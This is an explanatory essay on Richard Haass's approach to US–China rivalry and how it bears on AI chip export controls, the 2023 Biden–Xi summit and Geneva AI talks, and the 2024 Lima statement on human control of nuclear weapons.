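# Richard Haass on US–China rivalry and dialogue over artificial intelligence

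## Who is Richard Haass, and how does he want the United States to deal with China?

Richard Haass (born 1951) is an American former diplomat who led the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York research institute and membership organisation, from 2003 to 2023. He argues that the United States and China will stay rivals for the foreseeable future, and that Washington should manage the rivalry because it cannot end it. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now one of the main areas of that rivalry. Haass has said fairly little about AI directly, and much of what one can attribute to him on it follows from his wider view of China. He is not Ryan Hass, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington who also takes part in the debate about AI talks with Beijing.

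Haass did not specialise in China in government. He majored in Middle Eastern studies at Oberlin College, took a doctorate at Oxford, and worked in the Defense Department under Jimmy Carter and the State Department under Ronald Reagan. He then handled the Near East and South Asia on George H. W. Bush's National Security Council. Under George W. Bush he directed policy planning, the State Department's office for long-range thinking, and was a principal adviser to Secretary of State Colin Powell, according to a Council on Foreign Relations (2017) biography. He was also envoy to the Northern Ireland peace process, and he returned in 2013 to chair talks among the parties there, which broke down but laid the groundwork for an agreement a year later.

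This career probably partly explains his approach to China. Most of the disputes he worked on were ones that diplomats contain for decades without settling. He told the same students that nobody had ever solved nuclear proliferation but that governments had managed it to some extent, and he says much the same about China.

Since leaving the Council, he has been a senior counselor at the investment bank Centerview Partners. He writes about world affairs in a Friday newsletter, Home and Away, and in columns for Project Syndicate, which supplies opinion pieces to newspapers in many countries. He also comments on world affairs on Alternate Shots, a podcast with the journalist John Ellis, where AI sometimes comes up as a business story. In *From Munich to Machine Learning*, an episode from early 2026, Haass and Ellis talked about AI changing companies sooner than expected and investors betting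 against software firms.

### The June 2023 interview

In the last week of June 2023, days before he stepped down, Haass gave an interview to James Lindsay, the Council's director of studies. The transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S. Foreign Policy, With Richard Haass*, has a long passage on China and nothing on AI. Lindsay asked whether the two American parties were too eager to stand up to China, and Haass agreed that they were. He said he could hardly think of a difference between the Trump and Biden administrations on China, and that their shared approach was enough to make him question bipartisanship.

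Haass objected largely to the aims of American economic policy towards China. He said the policy consisted mainly of denial and, from the way officials described it, seemed intended to slow or stop Chinese growth. He did not oppose that growth, but he "might" oppose China taking "certain things and using them for military purposes". The distinction is real, but he did not develop it. He named no goods and did not say what to do about a product that helps both the economy and the army. He also wanted the United States to offer something positive, and regretted that it had stayed out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact among Pacific countries.

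Haass argued that Washington should not talk about ousting the Communist Party or encourage independence for Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. He thought the United States should live with China "pretty much as we see it". He wanted a managed relationship with a floor under it, meaning contacts and understandings that keep a quarrel from sliding into conflict. He did not think such a floor existed in 2023. He saw diplomacy recovering, but suspected that China mostly wanted to limit the economic pressure on it.

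Haass's example of a missing floor came from early February 2023, when a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted across the United States and Secretary of State Antony Blinken called off a trip to Beijing. Haass thought this was a mistake. He told Lindsay that countries have diplomats for the times when things go wrong, and should double their diplomatic efforts then. He added that the Biden administration worried too much about looking soft on China, and that a successful foreign policy would win political support on its own. Haass did not address the argument that a visit with the balloon still in the news might have dealt with little else, and might have taught Beijing that intrusions have no consequences. Blinken made the trip in June, four months late. No military crisis broke out in the meantime, so it is unclear how much harm the delay would have done if one had.

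When Lindsay asked where the two countries could cooperate, Haass said that for the immediate future the relationship should be judged more by what they could avoid than by what they could accomplish. His first priority was avoiding a conflict over Taiwan, which he said would be economically ruinous. Next, he wanted to limit Chinese help for Russia in its war on Ukraine and, with luck, get some Chinese help in ending it. He had little hope that China would help with North Korea or Iran.

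Haass deliberately left climate change off the list. He thought China needed to close some of its coal plants, which was a domestic choice, and that a big joint proposal by the American and Chinese envoys was not the answer. So although he wants more diplomacy with Beijing, he does not expect a joint declaration to replace national policy, and this is relevant when considering a declaration about AI.

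### The argument and the main objection to it

Haass has never set his position out as a formal argument, but his essays from 2018 onwards and the interview fit together as one:

1. The United States cannot stop China from becoming powerful. Haass (2018), in *The Crisis in U.S.-China Relations*, called holding China back unrealistic, and warned that the attempt would stir up Chinese nationalism and set the countries on a collision course.
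2. Outsiders cannot remake China's political system either, so American policy should concentrate on what China does abroad.
3. A war between the two countries would be a disaster, and even a cold war would be costly and would rule out cooperation that both need.
4. Washington still needs Beijing for some things. In 2018 he named North Korea, the next financial crisis and rules for cyberspace, among others.

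Haass argues for what he calls managed competition, which means accepting a lasting rivalry, preventing it from becoming a war, and cooperating where interests overlap. He used the phrase in his 2018 *Wall Street Journal* essay and developed it in a Project Syndicate column two years later. In *To the Brink With China*, he asked first for working crisis communications, so that the two militaries could keep an incident small. After the 2020 election he wanted a quiet strategic dialogue to agree on rules for the relationship. The United States would give up hopes of regime change, and China would accept limits on what it could do on its own in the South China Sea or around Taiwan.

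Haass takes a firm line on China. His 2018 essay calls for persuading Chinese officials that taking on the United States militarily would be "a fool's errand", for stronger alliances, and for tighter controls on Chinese investment in America. His 2020 essay *A Cold War With China Would Be a Mistake* defends most trade with China but makes an exception for technology and secrets, which Haass writes the United States "obviously must safeguard".

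The argument depends heavily on the claim that nobody can hold China back, which is more convincing about a whole economy than about a single technology. A government may be unable to stop a country of 1.4 billion people from growing richer but still be able to keep it some years behind in one technology. The danger of leaving the rivalry unmanaged is less controversial, at least among people who take part in dialogues about it, who are likely to believe in dialogue already. Thornton and Sparkman (2026), in *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization*, report that American and Chinese experts who met in May 2026 disagreed about the causes of the tension but agreed that competition would persist and that an unmanaged rivalry was too risky.

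The most serious objection is that the United States has tried this. For decades it met, traded and negotiated with China, and China grew stronger without becoming more liberal or more accommodating. Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner, who both later worked on Asia policy in the Biden administration, made this argument in "The China Reckoning", a 2018 *Foreign Affairs* essay reposted on the website Wenxuecity. They give earlier examples of Americans overestimating their power to steer China: George Marshall hoped to broker peace in the Chinese civil war, the Truman administration thought it could keep Mao's troops from crossing the Yalu River into Korea, and the Johnson administration expected Beijing to limit its part in Vietnam. A critic of Haass can go further and say that a floor mainly protects the side applying pressure, because the talks will continue whatever that side does.

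Haass accepts much of this criticism. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview he described an "unfounded optimism" that China would inevitably evolve in positive ways, and said that America had suffered for its lack of a strategy. He said the United States was right to let China into the World Trade Organization in 2001 but wrong not to monitor it afterwards. In 2020 he had argued that political and economic reform in China was "never really in the cards", and that economic integration was worthwhile anyway because it gave China a stake in Asian stability and another reason not to attack its neighbours. On this account, the critics have refuted the hope that China would reform, but managed competition does not depend on that hope. It requires Beijing to observe limits, which Beijing can do without becoming a democracy.

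This is in some tension with what Haass wrote in 2018, when he argued that engagement had never rested on hope alone because the United States had also kept its alliances and its air and naval forces in the region as a hedge. The two statements can both be true, since there was a military hedge but nobody enforced the trade terms. Haass has not reconciled them himself.

The reply works better against the complaint that China did not liberalise than against the complaint that China broke its word. The same 2018 essay records that Xi Jinping personally pledged not to militarise the South China Sea and that China militarised it anyway. Haass thinks American policy can shape this kind of conduct abroad. But if a promise from China's top leader did not hold, a believer in rules of the road has to explain what would make the next one hold. Haass could answer that the talks need deterrence and verification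 alongside them. That is reasonable, but it depends heavily on whether the United States can check what China is doing, which is harder with software than with an airstrip on a reef.

His position has changed little since. Caixin's *理查德·哈斯：中美合作应多于竞争* (2026) reports that Haass told a conference by video link in June 2026 that the United States and China should accept and manage their competition while looking for more cooperation. The headline means that cooperation between the two countries should outweigh competition, which is warmer than the "limited cooperation" he hoped for in 2018 and 2020.

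### Where AI comes in

AI matters to this kind of rivalry because it affects wealth, war and spying. A country whose firms automate office work, programming and research sooner can grow faster and pay for more of everything else. Armed forces can use AI to pick out targets, guide drones and plan supplies. Intelligence agencies can use it to sort intercepted messages and satellite images, and to search an opponent's software for ways in. The historian Hal Brands (2025), in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China*, argues that the country that leads in an era's key technologies tends to set that era's rules as well. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, has called technology, including AI and semiconductors, the central front of the competition with China. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, even compares the AI contest with the nuclear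 arms race, while Haass uses much calmer language.

AI chips are specialised processors, such as those of the American company Nvidia, that developers use to train and run large AI models. American firms lead in designing them, but other countries manufacture them (Taipei Times, 2025). Taiwan is the most important manufacturer, so a war over the island would cut off much of the world's supply. This would add to the ruin Haass spoke of, though he did not mention chips.

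Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods and technology to certain foreign buyers, or require a licence for it. In October 2022 the Biden administration used export controls to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Wright (2024) writes in *Has Biden's Chip-War Chief Met Her Match?* that the goal was to slow China's progress in AI. Eight months after the controls were introduced, Haass complained of a policy of denial, though he did not name them.

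The distinction Haass drew in 2023 between China's growth and China's military is hard to apply to dual-use technology, which serves both civilian and military purposes. The same AI chip, for example, can run a hospital's software or a weapons laboratory's simulations.

Official talks are between governments. Unofficial talks, which diplomats call track two, bring together scholars and former officials who can explore ideas without committing anyone. The meeting that Thornton and Sparkman describe was track two. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast episode that Ryan Hass hosts, covers seven years of meetings in a track two dialogue on AI and national security. By November 2026, the United States and China also had an official AI dialogue with an emergency channel for incidents, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

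Haass came to AI gradually. On a call in November 2017, he pointed to the lack of accepted rules for cyberspace, and when a student asked how technology was changing international relations, giving Bitcoin as an example, he talked about cryptocurrencies. His earliest statement on AI and China appears to be a single sentence in his *Wall Street Journal* essay of 19 October 2018. He wrote that American government and business would have to cooperate much more in developing critical fields such as AI to avoid being left behind by "Made in China 2025", Beijing's plan for advanced industries. In the same passage he praised controls on Chinese investment in the United States, but he did not propose restricting exports of American technology.

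He returned to the subject in September 2019, in his foreword to a task force report by Manyika, McRaven and Segal (2019), *Innovation and National Security*. AI was first on the task force's list of technologies in which it wanted America to be the predominant power. Haass noted that federal research spending had fallen from above 2 percent of national output in the 1970s to 0.7 percent in 2018, while China had raised its research spending by an average of 18 percent a year since 2000. He also observed that many technologies now in military use begin in civilian firms, which is the dual-use problem from the American side. He quoted the task force's judgement that "Slowing China down is not as effective as outpacing it."

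Those are the task force's words, and a president would not be expected to dissent in the foreword to his own institute's report. But he added in his own voice that the best answer to China was to compete more effectively, and that the response "must truly begin at home". He had used nearly the same phrase in the 2018 essay, and one of his books is titled *Foreign Policy Begins at Home*, so it is fair to read the passage as his own view. His later remarks on AI and China, which include a column on the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023 and the June 2026 conference appearance, shift from investment towards talks. At the conference he called for routine high-level meetings and closer cooperation on AI, as Nurmamat reported in *US-China talks need to be 'institutionalised' to ease tensions in AI era*.

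## What does Haass's position imply about limiting China's access to AI chips?

Haass has said very little about export controls, and mostly in passing. In *Summing up the Biden–Xi summit* (2023), a column The Strategist published five days after the two presidents met, he wrote that the last thing Xi and China's economy needed was "more US export controls, sanctions and tariffs", and that Xi wanted to avoid giving the United States a pretext for further economic measures. He was explaining why Xi had come to California, and he did not say whether the controls were wise. If anything, his remark about export controls suggests that they gave Washington some leverage.

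The other statement is from November 2025, after Donald Trump's trip to Asia. In a column that the Taipei Times (2025) carried, Haass wrote that new controls on advanced technology "seem to have been put on hold". He listed this and lower tariffs as part of the American side of a trade truce, again without approving or disapproving. He probably meant the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms in which they hold at least a 50% stake. The two governments agreed to suspend that rule and China's new controls on rare earths for one year, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The limits on AI chips stayed in force.

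Haass does not seem to have commented in columns or interviews on the H20 and H200 chips, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, or the chip rule of November 2026, though he may have done so in his weekly newsletter. The best guide to his likely view is therefore his 2023 remark that he did not oppose Chinese growth but might oppose some military uses of what China acquires.

### How the controls work

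The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets performance thresholds for chips. A company needs a licence to export a chip above the threshold to China, which the bureau can refuse or grant with conditions. It also considers who will use the chip and for what, and keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that face extra restrictions.

The main measure is total processing performance, which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. According to Nvidia's published specifications, an H200 does about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800.

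Chip designers can respond to a threshold by designing chips that stay under it. Nvidia designed the H20 in response to the 2023 controls, and the researcher Lennart Heim explained on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that new chips usually appear just below whatever line the government draws. The H20 is fairly weak for training large models but useful for inference, which means running a model that has already been trained.

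### From the 2022 rules to the H200

The restrictions began in August 2022, shortly before the October rules, when US officials privately told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get the H100, and China's military exercises after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan made the decision easier. The Biden administration tightened the rules in 2023 and issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, in January 2025. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

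The Trump administration announced a ban on H20 sales to China in April 2025 and dropped it in July, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the Treasury 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. Trump had asked for 20 percent, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, bargained him down, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). Beijing ordered regulators to investigate whether the chips had "loopholes and back doors", according to Miller's *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas*.

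On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, the best chip of its previous generation. Officials saw this as a compromise between banning all AI chip sales and allowing Blackwell, Nvidia's newest line. The Express Tribune (2025) reported that the Commerce Department would vet the buyers and that the government would take 25 percent as an import tax on chips arriving from Taiwan. One critic estimated in *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* that the deal would raise American tax revenue by only 0.13 percent. The Commerce Department followed with a licensing rule in January 2026.

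Officials and critics disagreed about how much the H200 would help China. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) reported that Trump had concluded the risk was low because Huawei already sold AI systems of comparable performance. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations press briefing that month, more than two years after Haass had left, said the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China. They can both be right because Huawei can build a strong system by linking many weaker chips, though this takes more chips and electricity, and China's factories can make only a limited number of chips.

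Beijing again held back. An opinion piece in The Wall Street Journal (2025) cited reports that China was considering $70 billion in new chipmaking incentives, along with limits on foreign chips in state-funded data centres. After his May 2026 visit to Beijing, Trump told reporters that China had "passed on" the H200 because it wanted to develop its own chips, according to *The Trump–Xi Summit* from The Bismarck Cables. But *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy institute, reported strong demand among Chinese companies.

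### The November 2026 rule and Congress

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent one abroad. ByteDance and Alibaba have trained language models on advanced American chips in third countries' data centres, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this practice, which the Treasury and the National Security Council had written, as the department stated in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

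The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. The data centre can be anywhere in the world, and the bureau adds together the capacity of linked data centres. A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, and it repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

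The headquarters test matters for Haass's distinction because it depends on where a customer is based, not on whether its work is civilian or military. The rule exempts commercial recommenders, which suggest products or videos to users, but still covers much civilian computing. This is deliberate, as Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power for both military and civilian AI models.

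It is unclear how firmly Trump will hold to the new rule. The rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Huang resigned from Nvidia over his ties to a Megaspeed executive, and the government later put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Trump then backed Huang's return, which dismayed the officials and lawmakers who want a harder line on China, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump's Embrace of Xi and Huang Stuns China Critics* (2026).

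Congress may pass its own limits on chip sales to China. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers access to controlled chips before sellers could get approval to supply China. Nvidia opposed it, as TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) notes, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that in late November 2026 the Republican congressman Michael McCaul said he expected support from both parties for a chip bill in the next Congress. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration would tighten controls itself if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

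### An H200 sale to an internet company

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200 chips to a large Chinese internet company that runs a shopping site and rents out computing power. Haass has not discussed a sale like this, so the following analysis of his distinction is not his own view.

The obvious argument for approving the sale is that the company will use the chips to recommend products, answer customers and train a language model. These uses all contribute to economic growth, which Haass says he does not oppose, and the Commerce Department can check that the buyer does not make weapons.

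However, the Chinese army could benefit without owning any chips. A military laboratory could rent time on the company's machines, perhaps through a front company. Or the company could train a model and publish it, as Chinese developers often do, and the army could download and adapt it. Vetting the buyer would not prevent the army from using a published model. Perry World House points to robust evidence that the Chinese military is interested in Nvidia's products, though Huang has repeatedly argued that it is not.

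The answer depends on how broadly one defines "military purposes". If Washington blocks only sales to the army and its suppliers, this sale goes ahead and the army probably benefits. If Washington blocks every sale that might help the army, it has to block nearly all advanced chips, which is the policy of denial Haass complained about in 2023. His distinction is not enough to choose between these policies. One would also need to know how much the sale adds to what the army can already get, and whether anyone can check how the company uses the chips.

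Chip controls are likely to be better at slowing a large civilian industry than at keeping AI from an army, which is roughly the reverse of what Haass wants. Many military uses, such as picking out targets in satellite images, probably need a few hundred chips, and smugglers can move that many. Training the largest models and serving them to hundreds of millions of customers takes far more. The military case for controls is much stronger for uses that depend on the most capable models, such as finding weaknesses in an opponent's software.

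Renting out chips might suit Haass's distinction better than selling them. If the company used H200s in an American-run data centre in Malaysia, the operator could vet the company, watch for suspicious customers and cut off access in a crisis. It would still struggle to tell what a finished model was for. An arrangement of this size would be about 13 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. The exporter would probably need a licence, since the company would use the chips for more than recommending products.

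### Do the controls work?

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is the American advantage most worth protecting. The United States had nearly 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing resources in September 2025, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China* (2025). Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* (2026) argues that the United States probably cannot manufacture more than China, so it needs better weapons, which require better chips.

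Opponents reply that controls shut American firms out of a large market and push China to make its own chips. ITIF argues that developers who have switched to another company's chips may not want to switch back, and that American chipmakers can spend their Chinese revenue on research.

*Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates how many times larger the computing power installed in the United States would be than the total available to Chinese firms under a looser and a tighter policy. In the looser scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through large American cloud providers. In the tighter one, the government enforces the remote-access rule, stops smuggling and withdraws H200 licences.

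| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking stays weak | 2030, if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

By these estimates, even if the self-reliance argument is completely right and tighter controls cause Chinese chipmaking to succeed, the United States would have a fivefold lead in 2030. That is the same lead it would have under looser controls with weak Chinese chipmaking, and it would have had a much larger lead in the meantime. Opponents of tighter controls would need to argue that the harm comes after 2030, or that the lost sales matter more than the lead.

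China's conduct also weakens their argument. Beijing launched "Made in China 2025" years before the chip controls, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200 when Washington offered them. If China pursues self-reliance whether or not Americans sell to it, the controls can only be part of the reason. But permitting sales that Beijing will limit anyway is also unlikely to do much harm. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) predicted that the H200 deal would not fundamentally change China's computing power.

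A lead in computing power does not guarantee a lead in AI. DeepSeek's release of a strong and cheap model in early 2025 showed that good engineering can make up for some missing chips. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed, but RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* points out that DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia H800 chips bought before the October 2023 controls covered them, and that its founder named access to chips as the company's biggest problem. The release is therefore weak evidence about the later rules. Chinese analysts whom Tao cites accept that tighter controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing power, but they also expect such controls to speed up the shift to domestic chips.

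The value of a temporary lead depends on how fast AI improves. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended looser controls partly by arguing that progress had plateaued, but events in 2026 have made that premise outdated. Rhodium Group writes that AI that builds its own successors without human help may be near. A two-year delay could matter enormously if the first country to build such AI gains a decisive advantage, but China has time to catch up if the effects come gradually.

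*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends targeted restrictions together with sustained investment in American innovation. This is close to what Haass wrote in his 2019 foreword and is probably the best guess at his view of chip controls today. In the November 2025 column, he warned that cuts to federal research funding, attacks on universities and severe limits on immigration put America's long-term competitiveness in doubt, which implies that Washington was making poor use of the time gained through the controls.

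## What did the November 2023 Biden–Xi meeting achieve on AI and nuclear weapons?

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. They announced nothing about AI and nuclear weapons until they met in Lima a year later, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A few days before the Woodside meeting, the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Biden and Xi were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. According to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China*, experts doubted this because neither government had shown any sign of accepting a binding limit. At his press conference, Biden said only that experts from both countries would meet to discuss "risk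 and safety issues".

### How the two governments described the agreement

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI. It reports that Biden and Xi agreed that government talks should address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and make AI safer.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) also records an agreement to hold government talks on AI, alongside a working group on narcotics. It presents AI as a field for cooperation, like trade or climate change, and does not mention AI risks or safety, whereas Washington had announced talks about AI's dangers. It also records Xi's complaint that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's interests, and Beijing's wish to have the controls lifted.

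Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the agreement "a modest deliverable" in Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023), *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*. He advised Washington to prioritize exchanging best practices over binding agreements, because each country's own regulations would do more to make AI safe than any joint agreement. Haass had made a similar point about climate change five months earlier, saying that closing Chinese coal plants was a domestic choice.

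### Haass's verdict

Two days after the summit, Haass (2023) called it "a useful meeting" but "something less than a reset" in his Project Syndicate column, which The Strategist later reprinted. He expected competition to remain the main feature of the US–China relationship.

Haass thought Biden and Xi had come for different reasons. Biden wanted calm because the wars in Ukraine and Gaza already stretched the United States, but with an election a year away he also had to look tough on China. Xi was weakened by high youth unemployment, falling exports and foreign investment, and heavy debt, and he wanted to avoid further American economic measures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Meeting Low Expectations* also guessed that Xi hoped the summit's results would prevent or delay new export controls.

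AI takes up very little of the column. Haass listed talks on AI risks among the things the presidents had agreed, and wrote later that the summit "appeared to produce the promise" of more cooperation on climate change and on regulating AI. He thought the important question was whether the promise would lead to "meaningful concrete action". Neither government had mentioned regulation, so he may have read slightly more into the agreement than it contained.

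Haass did not say what would count as concrete action, but his comments on the military hotlines that the presidents restored at the same meeting give some idea. He welcomed the hotlines but wrote that it was an open question whether anyone could rely on them in an incident, and to what effect. If he applied the same standard to AI, the talks would have to change what one of the governments did.

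### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

The governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi met. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. It also included Commerce Department officials, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024).

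Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The Chinese account, which the website Geopolitechs translated, lists officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

US officials had kept expectations low. One told reporters beforehand that the talks would not focus on "any particular deliverables" (The Washington Times, 2024). Another said the two governments disagreed on many AI topics but hoped to explore whether all countries could accept some of the same rules, according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

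Afterwards both governments called the discussion constructive, but each also made its complaints public. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reported that the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and that the Chinese had protested against American restrictions. China also wanted the United Nations to take the lead in setting global rules for AI.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) blames a mismatch between the Americans, who brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, and the Chinese, who brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give much the same explanation and recommend that both countries send senior officials and real technical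 experts.

The official lists only partly support this. China did send people from the ministries that fund and regulate AI, although a diplomat was in charge. The bigger problem was probably that the governments had different goals. Singer notes that in 2024 the United States refused to trade chips for safety commitments, so Beijing could not get what it mainly wanted, and having more engineers in the room would not have changed that. Haass's column looks perceptive here because he had named relief from economic pressure as Xi's main concern.

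Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later conceded that the Geneva talks produced no significant results. In Sullivan (2026), *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, he adds that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work, but he does not name them. There seems to have been no second round before Biden left office. The two countries did co-sponsor each other's AI resolutions at the UN General Assembly, though such resolutions are not binding.

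### The Lima statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The sentence does not mention AI, although it comes in a paragraph about AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, made the link explicit by writing "human control, instead of AI" in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024).

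The American readout also has a sentence about developing military AI in a prudent and responsible way. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's main account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the sentence on nuclear weapons but omits this one. A spokesperson's summary a few hours later, the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), includes both. Beijing therefore accepted the sentence on military AI but gave it less prominence.

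In a 2022 UN working paper, the United States, Britain and France had already promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). The United States put similar language into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, then removed it. According to Breaking Defense, Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department official responsible, said the language might have become a "stumbling block" for other countries.

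In May 2024 another State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to match the American promise, according to OODA Loop's *US Official Urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control* (2024). After the Geneva talks, *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from the Singaporean research school RSIS, suggested human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for future talks. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* also credits five years of unofficial discussions between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing with laying the groundwork.

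### What the statement covers

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and systems through which leaders receive warning, decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons. The process differs between countries, and much of it is secret, but a response to an apparent missile attack goes roughly like this:

| Step | What happens | What AI might do | Does the Lima statement cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
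| Warning | Satellites and radars pick up a possible launch | Separate missiles from background noise | No |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real and how large it is | Combine the data and estimate the probability of an attack | No |
| Advice | Commanders brief the leader and set out the options | Draft or rank the options | No |
| Decision | The leader orders a strike or holds back | Make the choice itself | Yes |
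| Transmission | Command centres authenticate the order and send it to the crews | Route and check messages | Only if software sent an order that no human had given |

In the right-hand column, "decision" means the leader's final choice, which is the natural reading. A broader reading is possible, because US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions, one of which, decision-making, includes assessment, review and consultation, as explained by Shanahan, a retired American general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre. Under that definition, humans would have to control the advice as well. Neither government has published a definition, so each can choose the reading that suits it. The 2022 promise by the three Western powers was clearer, because "informing and executing" covers what comes before and after the leader's choice.

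AI is most likely to be useful in the early steps, but it may also do harm there without anyone noticing. In some scenarios a leader has only minutes, and people under that kind of pressure tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias. Shanahan also worries about systems outside the nuclear chain. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on an opponent's forces, and the summary could influence a nuclear briefing without the leader knowing that AI was involved. Tracing such influences would be difficult because the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command, control and communications systems.

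AI could also make nuclear war more likely without having any role in the decision to launch, a risk the Lima statement does not address. If AI let one country reliably track another's missile submarines and mobile launchers, the other country might fear losing its ability to retaliate and be more tempted to strike first in a crisis.

How far armed forces have gone is hard to establish. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into these systems. A year later, Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to do so. The situation may have changed in that year, or the two may define integration differently. Mennesson and Harjani describe both Washington and Beijing as opaque on the subject in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2025).

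### The false alarm of September 1983

In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was the officer on watch at a Soviet early-warning centre when his screens showed five American missiles, perhaps 20 minutes from impact. He reasoned that a real American attack would be much larger, because five missiles could do little damage to the Soviet nuclear forces and would certainly bring retaliation. He treated the warning as false and did not recommend a counterstrike. According to Brookings, the sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off unusual clouds.

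The warning step failed here, but Petrov caught the mistake at the assessment step, so no Soviet leader had to decide whether to retaliate. If a program had done Petrov's job and reported an attack with high confidence, commanders would have presented the options for retaliation, and the Soviet leader, with a few minutes left, might have ordered a launch. This would have complied with the Lima statement, since a human would have made the decision, even though he would have based it on false information.

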